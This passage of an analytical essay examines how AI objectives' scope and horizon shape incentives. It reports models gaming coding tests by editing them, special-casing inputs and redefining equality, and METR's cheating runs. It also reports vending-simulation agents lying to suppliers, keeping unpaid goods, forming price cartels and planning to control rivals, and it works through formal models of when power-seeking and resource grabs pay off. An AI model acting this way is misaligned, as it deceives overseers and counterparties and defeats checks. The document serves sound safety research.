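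Yuan and colleagues interpret much of this behaviour as agents doing whatever it takes to finish a task when they meet an obstacle. The behaviour is evidence that a task-scoped objective doesn't keep a system's methods within the limits a user would expect. It is much weaker evidence that the agents had objectives beyond the task, because the shortcuts served that task. Some of the shortcuts were also things a skilled programmer might do with permission.

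### Code and the tests that score it

An AI system's work on software is unusually easy to score, because an automated test can run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Partly for this reason, programming dominates the evaluation of AI agents. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks onto the American labour market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*. The benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment, while management received only 1.4% of the examples that they analysed. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark designers choosing, for convenience, work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify.

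For a coding task of this kind, the score measures how many tests pass. A company may build on the code for years, but what happens to it after the tests run doesn't affect the score. A system with access to the tests could also raise its score by changing them, which a translator could not do with its reference sentences.

Suppose a dental clinic's booking software sometimes gives two patients the same appointment, and an AI system has to fix the bug. Training rewards the system when the tests pass. At least three objectives are consistent with that reward.

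| Objective | Scope | When outcomes stop counting | When more resources stop helping | Other things worth affecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the tests | The tests and the code's behaviour on their inputs | When the tests have run | Once every test passes | The test files and the program that runs them |
| Make the software work | Every booking that staff or patients might enter | When the clinic replaces the software | Late, since more checking finds rarer faults | Later edits by careless programmers |
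| Help the clinic succeed | Patients, staff, competitors and rent | No fixed date | Late, if ever | Almost anything that brings in patients |

If the tests are correct and out of the system's reach, an honest repair satisfies all three objectives and earns the full reward, so even thousands of such tasks wouldn't show which objective the system had learned. The objectives lead to different behaviour only in unusual cases. If a test contains a mistake, a system that aims to pass the tests would reproduce the mistake, but one that aims for working software would report it. If the clinic would be better off with a paper diary, only a system that aims for the clinic's success would have a reason to recommend one.

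Drexler's sketch of an automated design service divides the work among several systems instead of asking one to pursue the client's success. One would translate the client's wishes into technical specifications, and another would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the objectives and constraints. The client could discuss the candidates before anyone built them, and other systems would learn from the products in use. None of them would have the task of optimising the state of the world. Applied to the clinic, this approach gives the coding system an objective somewhere between passing a test file and keeping the software working for years. It relies on people to notice when a specification leaves out something important.

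### What happens when the tests are wrong

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated passing the tests from writing correct software by making the tests contradict the written description of what the code should do. They used a language model to alter tests from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of realistic repairs to larger software projects. A "one-off" alteration changed a single expected answer, so that a test might require a function to return 5 where the description implied 4. A "conflicting" alteration kept the original test and added a contradictory one.

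A system that followed the description could not pass these tests, so every pass had to come from a shortcut. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept only altered tests that failed both with the original correct repair and with no repair. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description.

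OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Some counted the calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different outputs. The Claude models in the study, all from 2025, mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

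The results only partly fit the explanation that these models had learned the objective of passing tests. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues changed only the instructions. The loosest version told the model to implement the description and pass all the tests, so its passes were partly a response to a contradictory request. The strictest version told it to stop if it found a flaw. A system whose only objective was passing tests would have had no reason to behave so differently.

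The SWE-bench results are harder to explain as confusion about the request, because the 54% rate came with strict instructions and looser ones raised it only to 66%. When models had an explicit way to stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The behaviour seems to depend on the model's instructions and options as well as on any fixed tendencies it learned in training.

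Other changes limited the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped models from editing the files, though models could still write special code for the inputs they saw. A system that can't see or edit the tests that score it has less to gain from anything except good work. But seeing the tests also helps an honest programmer, so a developer has to accept either lower performance or some remaining shortcuts.

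### How test-gaming changes a measurement

METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI models, ran into the same problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and METR uses it to track progress between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

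METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

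METR's estimate depended heavily on what it did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the highest is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

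The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty because they score different objectives. The score measures whether the model got the test environment to register a pass by any method if cheating counts as success, and whether it solved the problem within the rules if cheating counts as failure. Somebody has to inspect the runs to apply the second rule, so METR's 11.3-hour estimate depends on how many cheating runs it detected. Any that it missed would have counted as honest successes and raised the estimate.

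## Objectives over a firm's results and over the state of the world

A system scored on a firm's profit can raise its score at the expense of the customers, suppliers and competitors it deals with, whereas a model that cheats on a coding test takes nothing from anyone in particular.

### What a year's profit depends on

For a shop that sells one product, a year's profit is roughly:

profit = (price − unit cost) × units sold − rent − refunds − fines

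The shop sets the price, but suppliers affect the unit cost, customers and nearby shops affect how many units it sells, and courts and regulators impose the fines. If any of them behaved differently, the same plan would earn a different score, so the objective's scope includes all of them.

The formula treats honest and dishonest savings the same. Suppose a shop buys 500 cans a month at $1 each, and a false story about a cheaper supplier gets the price down to 80 cents. The shop gains $100 a month, as it would from a bulk discount of the same size. Honesty and the law affect the score only if breaking them costs money before scoring stops. A supplier who discovers the lie in January can charge more for the rest of the year, but one who discovers it in late December can barely affect that year's profit.

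Scoring stops at the end of the year, but the supplier's losses, the firm's debts and the harm to any competitor it has ruined remain. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated vending business, contrasts running a business with tests that end when a task or transaction is complete, because a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. It lists several similar tests, including one with a supermarket and another with up to four online shops that share a warehouse. Most of them score agents mainly on accumulated economic results.

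### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model researched products, emailed wholesalers, ordered stock and set prices. It directed a second AI agent, which stood in for a human worker or a robot, to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies. A formula determined how many items customers bought, based on price, variety, weather and the day of the week.

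Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while a person who didn't know the task beforehand reached $844 in a single attempt. But the model's results varied widely. In its shortest run, it wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

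Backlund and Petersson designed the test partly with safety in mind. They point out that many hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire capital, though the ability to do so would also make AI useful in business.

Their company, Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, later released a harder version called *Vending-Bench 2*. It runs for a simulated year, with suppliers who may try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now only the bank balance on the last day. The agent's instructions include this rule and specify that unrealised profits don't count. Unsold stock therefore adds nothing to the score, so the rule rewards an agent for selling everything before the year ends. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

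Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

The scores are still far from saturation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The estimate doesn't imply that anyone has earned that much.

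### Conduct towards suppliers, customers and rivals

Lying to suppliers is the most consistent kind of misconduct in these simulations. Inc. quotes emails in which Claude Opus 4.6 told a wholesaler that other distributors were offering crisps at 50 to 80 cents a packet, quotes that Andon Labs says the model made up. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented supplier bids while reaching a record average balance. In September 2026, Andon Labs found that all three of the newest models it tested deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

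The scoring rule also gives an agent a reason to refuse refunds, even when the customer deserves one. A refund lowers the balance immediately, and a dissatisfied customer affects the score only if the agent loses later sales as a result.

Rivals can reduce an agent's profit by cutting prices, and Andon Labs says competition in the Arena leads to price wars. An agent therefore has a reason to influence its rivals as well as undercut them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

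Fable 5's plan is a small example of an instrumental incentive to gain power. Nobody had instructed the model to control anyone, but controlling a rival's supplies would have helped it make money. The objective that produced this incentive covered one vending business for one simulated year.

The suppliers and rivals in these tests were AI models, and nobody lost real money. A model that recognises a simulation might treat deception as part of the game, just as a person who is honest in business may bluff at poker. TechRepublic warns that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business. The tests are good evidence that current models can find profitable forms of dishonesty, but weaker evidence of how often they would use them with real suppliers.

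### How much the instruction explains

All of this conduct helps an agent maximise its balance, as instructed, at least when nobody catches it. Claude Opus 4.7 was even told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The models might therefore seem to have simply been following orders.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that, on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deception and power-seeking seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and earned less than its predecessor. The objective gave all four models a reason to deceive suppliers, but whether a model acted on that reason seems to have depended on its training.

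The results don't show a simple relationship between deception and profit. Opus 4.8's lower score might suggest that honesty reduces profit, but Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still finished well behind Opus 5. Andon Labs attributes high scores to steady work throughout the year and to good purchase prices, which a model can get by negotiating persistently or finding a better supplier.

These comparisons change the model and keep the task, so they can't isolate the effect of the wording. A direct test would run the same model many times under each of two instructions, one asking for the highest balance and the other for the highest balance from honest and lawful trade. If deception disappeared under the second instruction, much of it would be due to the wording. In the coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues, changing only the instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set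 of tasks, so the effect here could be large.

According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. An agent with that prompt might try to weaken its rivals to avoid shutdown as well as to make money, so its conduct is poor evidence of what a profit objective alone would produce.

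### Real shops

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's deployed agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, though staff often intervened. One agent gave customers credit for its happy hour, which amounted to lending them money on terrible terms.

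Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found the same weakness when they persuaded an AI-run kiosk to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism adds that the kiosk started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, although a second AI agent was acting as chief executive.

Later versions did better. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin and opened shops in New York and London. But the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

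Profit was the specified objective in both the simulations and the shops, but the shop agents often behaved as if their objective was to satisfy whoever was talking to them. One explanation is that developers train chat models to be helpful, and a customer asking for a discount looks like a user asking for help. Another is that the older models in the shops were bad at business. Newer models earned more in the simulations, but they didn't face reporters asking for free snacks there. The shops show at least that instructing a system to pursue profit doesn't ensure that it will.

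### Profit without a limit

The vending agent's objective has a wide scope for such a small business, but it has a fixed end. Drexler warns that without such limits, the broad knowledge he considers harmless in a translator could "engender enormous risks" if it served "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations".

He doesn't spell out the mechanism, but the effect of a longer horizon is easy to calculate. Suppose a firm makes the same profit every year, and its objective counts each year's profit at 95% of the value of the year before. The total is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times one year's profit. A change in the law that raised profits by 1% forever would be worth 20% of a year's profit, compared with 1% if only the current year counted. The firm with the long horizon could therefore justify spending up to 20 times as much on lobbying, or on bribes if it expected to escape punishment.

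Removing the other limits has similar effects. A firm that can expand into any market can always use more capital, so its objective saturates late or not at all. The objective's scope also grows with each market the firm enters, and eventually includes the politicians who write the firm's regulations.

Companies run by people already have some of these incentives. Drexler notes that entities in today's economy pursue self-preservation, resources and better technology. But the people who run a company also have other aims. A manager may refuse to cheat a supplier because she would be ashamed of it, or because she could go to prison. An autonomous corporation would lack these restraints unless its designers built in something equivalent.

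### A service with global effects

An objective over the state of the world counts outcomes wherever they occur. Curing cancer is a better example here than the paperclip-making machine writers often use, because people do want systems to work on cancer.

Suppose a system's score is the number of cancer deaths worldwide, and fewer is better. The answers to the four questions are then very different from those for a translator:

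- The score measures the health of everybody on Earth.
- Scoring has no natural end, because new cases appear for as long as people live.
- Almost everything the system does persists, including the hospitals it builds and the money it takes from other projects.
- Almost anything could improve the score, from a better drug to control of a government's health budget.

Drexler discusses a version of this example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. Soares warned that this goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people for experiments, or covering the planet with robotic laboratories. The literal objective of minimising deaths from cancer would be worse in one respect, because the system's score would improve if people died earlier from something else.

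Suppose another system tests 200 compounds on tumour cells in one laboratory and is scored on how closely its results match those of a repeat experiment. One of the compounds might become a drug that saves millions of lives, but if cancer deaths doubled and the laboratory results stayed the same, the system's score wouldn't change. In the notation U(o, w(o)), both systems' outputs alter the state of the world w, but only the first system's U depends on the number of people who die.

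Drexler's reply to Soares depends on this distinction and relies on dividing cancer research into many separate tasks. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do all of them as a single task. He expects human oversight to remain strong in funding, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment, partly because law and institutional rules require it. AI could also help with oversight, for example by describing how a research proposal would be likely to affect people.

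Drexler applies a similar distinction to the economy, which as a whole tends to accumulate resources and improve technology, although nobody has planned this as an overall goal. He calls such tendencies tropisms, by analogy with a plant growing towards light, and argues that they don't make the economy an agent with a will. Many components with local objectives can therefore produce global effects, and keeping each objective narrow doesn't guarantee that the combined effects will be good.

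The separation is hardest to maintain when a system decides which research to fund. A laboratory can check a cell experiment without deciding what human lives are worth, but someone who chooses between a cancer trial and a malaria vaccine has to compare benefits to different people. A system scored on the results of that choice would have something close to an objective over the state of the world.

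As with advisers, Drexler proposes that AI systems offer a set of options and people choose among them. He says that preparing the options doesn't commit a system to a utility function over world states. This works to the extent that people can judge the options. Drexler also suggests training systems to predict what people would approve of, but he admits that the criteria for approval may be "intractable for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs". If cancer research is divided up, many of the tasks don't need a world objective, but somebody still has to choose between priorities.

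### Stated preferences over world states

A language model might have preferences about the world even if its developers never gave it a world objective. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of short descriptions of outcomes and fitting a utility function to the answers. A utility function fits only if the choices are fairly consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't be maximising any fixed score over the three.

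The paper found that more capable models gave more consistent answers, and that the fitted functions predicted these models' choices better. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this kind of measurement in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' expressed preferences were highly unstable across question formats, and that small differences in method could change an evaluation's result. A preference that reverses when the answer options appear in a different format is hard to treat as a goal that the model would pursue consistently.

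Even a stable stated preference may not be an objective. A model could always say that it prefers fewer deaths from malaria and still translate a sentence exactly as it would without that preference. Stronger evidence would be a model that sacrificed the quality of its translation, or took some unrequested action, to reduce malaria deaths. A survey of the model's answers can't show whether it would do this. The choices it makes in a survey do show that a model can rank states of the whole world even though its developers score it only on text, so a model with narrow outputs may still represent broad outcomes.

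### The five cases compared

The table uses one typical scoring rule for each case.

| Case | Scope | Horizon | Saturation | Output or consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An answer: translate one sentence | The original sentence and its meaning | When the translation is complete | Early | Output |
| A screen: file a test expense claim | The websites and files that the checker reads | When the agent stops | Once every checkpoint passes | Consequences inside the test computer |
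| A codebase: repair a bug | The code's behaviour in the tests | When the tests finish | Once every test passes | Output, unless the system can change the tests |
| A firm: largest bank balance after a year | Customers, suppliers, rivals, and the law where it affects costs | One year | Late or never | Consequences for the firm's account |
| The world: fewest cancer deaths | Everyone's health and whatever affects it | No fixed end | Late or never | Consequences everywhere |

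Objectives over a firm's results and over the state of the world reach further than the first three cases in every column of this table, but the order within each group is less clear. The screen task comes before the codebase because a codebase can last for years. But under these scoring rules, the screen agent that files the claim may have the wider scope, since its score depends on many websites and on what a simulated user tells it. The coding system would have the wider scope if its score depended on whether the software still worked five years later.

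An objective over a firm's results can also give a system more reason to avoid shutdown than an objective over the whole world, if the firm's objective has a longer horizon. A system that maximises the number of vaccinations worldwide tomorrow has a much wider scope than the vending agent, but its horizon is one day. The unconstrained corporation in Drexler's warning has no final date, so it would have more reason than the vaccination system to protect itself from being shut down next year.

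## When a limited objective makes outside resources worth taking

An unconstrained corporation can always use more money and time, but Drexler argued that a system with one small job would only waste effort by gathering resources. Whether he is right about a particular job depends on what it takes to get the resources, how much they add to the system's score, and whether they arrive before outcomes stop counting. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a small mathematical model of when an agent gains by taking resources from a part of the world that doesn't affect its score.

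### A world made of regions

The model divides the world into n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ, which might describe a factory, a forest or a town. The agent acts in the regions step by step, and it can always do nothing. It divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. A resource can be energy, matter, a machine or a technique. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool.

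The objective gives each region a score and adds the scores up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

U depends only on the final state, and the agent chooses the plan that maximizes U. If Uᵢ is the same whatever happens in region i, the agent is indifferent to that region, and the region lies outside the objective's scope. Under a task-scoped objective, the agent is indifferent to every region except the task's own.

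Resources outside an objective's scope can still help achieve it. A baker may care only about how many loaves are ready by evening, but his neighbour's firewood would heat his oven.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it adds nothing to the pool. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that never shrinks the pool and at some point enlarges it. It may need resources to start, but it returns them, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best plan leaves unused, then at least one best plan takes something from that region, though another might leave it alone. Extra resources can't lower the score, because the agent doesn't have to use them.

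### When every best plan takes something

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the agent has to take something to do its best. Let u be the highest score that the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that needs extra resources, and suppose that a cheap lunch in region i supplies them without using anything that b needs. Then:

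If Uᵢ is constant and U(b) > u, every best plan takes resources from region i.

In the proof, an agent that takes the cheap lunch and follows b scores U(b) plus the constant value of region i. An agent that takes nothing from region i scores at most u plus the same constant, which is less, so no plan that takes nothing from region i can be the best one.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that isn't indifferent. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the score. Then:

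If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every best plan still takes resources from region i.

At worst, taking resources moves region i from its best state to its worst, which lowers the agent's utility by Δuᵢ. If the gain elsewhere is larger than Δuᵢ, the agent still has a net gain in utility.

The important condition in both theorems is U(b) > u, which means that the job can still go better with more resources. Neither theorem requires an objective with a wide scope. Searching for the largest possible prime meets the condition despite its narrow scope, but deciding whether 1,000,003 is prime doesn't. The theorem also doesn't apply to Drexler's translator if its score counts the computing it uses as well as the quality of the sentence.

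### Four bits outside the task

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X marks a bit that has been used up. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy in a region to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The score is the number of 1s in each region, multiplied by that region's weight.

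The following case uses these rules, but its numbers and arithmetic don't come from the paper. The task region starts as 1000, and each 1 in it is worth 1 point. An outside region starts as 1111, and each 1 in it is worth w points. Here w is a number, no longer the state of the world.

The agent's objective is to turn the three 0s in the task region into 1s, and each flip uses one unit of energy. It can get some energy within the region by burning one of the 0s, but then it can never turn that bit into a 1. The table shows the best result for each number of outside bits the agent burns.

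| Outside bits burned | Task region at the end | Outside region at the end | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 110X | 1111 | 2 + 4w |
| 1 | 111X | 111X | 3 + 3w |
| 2 | 111X | 11XX | 3 + 2w |
| 3 | 1111 | 1XXX | 4 + w |

Burning one outside bit gains 1 point at home and loses w outside, so it is worthwhile when w is below 1. Burning two more gains only 1 more point, because the agent now keeps the 0 that it would otherwise have burned at home, and loses another 2w. This is worthwhile when w is below 0.5. The agent therefore does best by burning three outside bits if w is below 0.5, one if w is between 0.5 and 1, and none if w is above 1.

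The agent's interference is therefore a matter of degree, and widening the objective's scope reduces it. When w is 0, the objective is entirely task-scoped and the outside region loses three quarters of its bits. When w is 1.2, the objective covers twice as many bits and the outside region stays intact.

Theorem 3 guarantees interference in only part of this range. Here u is 2, the best plan with outside energy scores 4 in the task region, and Δuᵢ is 4w, so the theorem applies when 4 > 2 + 4w, or when w is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the condition fails but the agent still burns one bit. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its condition allows for losing the value of the whole outside region, while burning one bit loses only w.

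The protection also depends on the outside region already being in a state that the agent scores highly. Suppose the region starts as 1010 and w is 2. The agent then burns two 0s in the task region and uses the energy to turn the outside region into 1111. If people live there and prefer 1010, the wider objective hasn't helped them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue more generally that an agent in the Bit Universe either uses a region for fuel or rearranges it, and that neither is likely to suit the complicated preferences of the people living there.

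Saturation limits the damage, an effect that the paper's example leaves out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that there are always plenty of 0s elsewhere for the agent to flip, so it burns all the bits in a region of weight zero, or all but one. The task above has only three 0s. Even if the outside region had a million bits, burning three would be enough, and the agent would have no reason either to burn or to spare the rest.

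The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that richer supplies elsewhere don't protect Earth if stripping it still yields more resources than it uses. They note that a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds around a hundred million joules in living matter. They argue likewise that an agent prefers trade to force only while trade yields more. Their reply works for an agent that can always use more energy, but an agent that needs only three units will take them from wherever they are easiest to get, so abundance elsewhere may well keep it away from Earth.

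### Adding a clock

The agent in this model can take as many steps as it likes, and only the final state counts, but a deadline can change how many outside bits it burns. In the same example with w at 0.3, the agent burns three outside bits when it has unlimited time. Energy from a burned bit is available only at the next step, and the agent can flip only one bit per region at each step. If it has to stop after two steps, it can flip at most one bit, and the best fuel for that is a 0 at home, so it burns nothing outside. With three steps it burns one outside bit, and with four it burns three.

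A short formula captures the same effect outside the Bit Universe. It isn't in the paper either. Suppose that gaining some resource takes T hours and costs c points of score, and that the resource then adds g points an hour. If outcomes count for H hours from now, the resource brings in g × (H − T) points. It is worth taking only if this exceeds c, which means:

H > T + c/g

Suppose a system could get access to a second computer in 10 hours by neglecting work worth 30 points, and would then earn 2 extra points an hour. It would break even after 10 + 30/2 = 25 hours. The second computer is a waste for a system whose objective ends after 24 hours, as Drexler says, but worth having if the objective ends after 26 hours.

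Now suppose a more capable system could get the same access in 2 hours for 6 points. Its threshold is 2 + 6/2 = 5 hours. The threshold is exact for a system of a given ability, but it falls as ability grows, so an objective that was too short last year to make taking the access worthwhile may be long enough this year.

Saturation can make outside resources not worth taking, however long the horizon. If the score can rise by only 20 more points before it reaches its ceiling, the system can never make up a loss of 30. Fading weights can have a similar effect, even in an objective with no final date. If each hour counts for 5% less than the hour before, the extra 2 points an hour from the eleventh hour onwards add up to less than 24, so the first system never makes up its 30 lost points. If each hour counts for only 1% less, they add up to about 180.

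### How fast the threshold might move

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI systems are becoming able to complete longer tasks. It is relevant to T and c, and to whether a system could carry out the plan at all, but despite its name it isn't the H in the formula. A model that can do a day's programming may be asked only to translate one sentence, and its objective then ends once the sentence is translated.

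According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November 2026, METR released a version with much longer tasks, on which some abilities continued to improve exponentially. METR finds these abilities increasingly hard to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had already enlarged its set of tasks once that year, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly exhausted too.

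If T and c halved each time METR's figure doubled, the 25-hour threshold would fall to 12.5 hours after four months and to about 3 hours after a year. No measurement shows that T and c fall at this rate, and there are reasons to expect them to fall more slowly.

One reason is that METR's scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system therefore improves much less in going from 3 minutes to 30 than in going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend seems more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic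 error in those times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more important reason is that taking resources in the real world is not much like a task that can be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems can handle only far shorter tasks in real work than on METR's benchmark, and that the gap is growing. Gaining access to somebody else's computers might be closer to a benchmark task, since the attempt either works or fails, but lasting influence over a company or a market would depend much more on judgment.

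### Carlsmith's conditions

The formula assumes that a system gives up a fixed amount to get a resource and is certain to get it. But a system that tries to take what people don't want it to have can fail, and it may have other motives for not trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions for this kind of power-seeking in his essay series on solving the alignment problem.

Some of the conditions for a system to seek power concern its planning. It has to be able to make plans and choose among them, its behaviour has to follow from those plans, and it has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to consider seizing power. Other conditions concern its motives. It must care at least somewhat about results in the world, over a period long enough to get power and use it. Carlsmith's example of too short a period is a coding task due in ten minutes, where hacking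 into extra computers might help in principle but there may not be time. He expects many useful tasks to be too short to reward large-scale power-seeking, with exceptions such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

The remaining conditions determine whether the attempt is worth it overall. Carlsmith compares the best plan for seizing power with the best plan that doesn't involve it, using four quantities and a probability:

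- Satisfaction (S) is how good the best ordinary plan is by the system's own standards.
- Ambition (A) is how much it values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- The probability (p) is its estimate of the chance of success.

He illustrates them with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to leave her normal life behind. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she would value the money as a fugitive, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison.

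Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but if the quantities are on one scale, his comparison comes to roughly this:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose that S is 2, A is 10, I is 3 and F is 8. Seizing power is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two in three. If I rises to 9, seizing power isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. The same factors change the threshold in the formula for time. If the attempt to reach the second computer succeeds only half the time, and a failed attempt loses a further 10 points, the threshold rises from 25 hours to 45.

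Developers can therefore shape a system's motives, by making it more averse to theft or more content with its ordinary work. They can also shape its options, by making theft difficult and likely to fail. Carlsmith compares this with preventing crime, which relies both on teaching children that crime is wrong and on making it hard to get away with.

Much of this protection would disappear if a system could take over easily and by many different routes. Its chance of success would be close to 1, so fear of failure would hardly matter, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it was unwilling to do. Whether it tried to take over would then depend only on whether A is larger than S. Carlsmith thinks the traditional case for expecting AI to seek power depends heavily on the assumption that a system would be in this position. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent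 system could be, but also thinks that people may be able to prevent it.

### Proofs, chess and a single paperclip

The remark about chess that Drexler attributes to Minsky fits this analysis, though its origin is uncertain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a standard AI textbook, report a version in which Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs. Stephen Omohundro, who had argued before Bostrom that most goals give an AI system the same basic drives, used chess as his example. In Self-Aware Systems' *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), he explained that he chose chess because it is simple and seems harmless, and that the argument covers almost any simple goal, with exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off.

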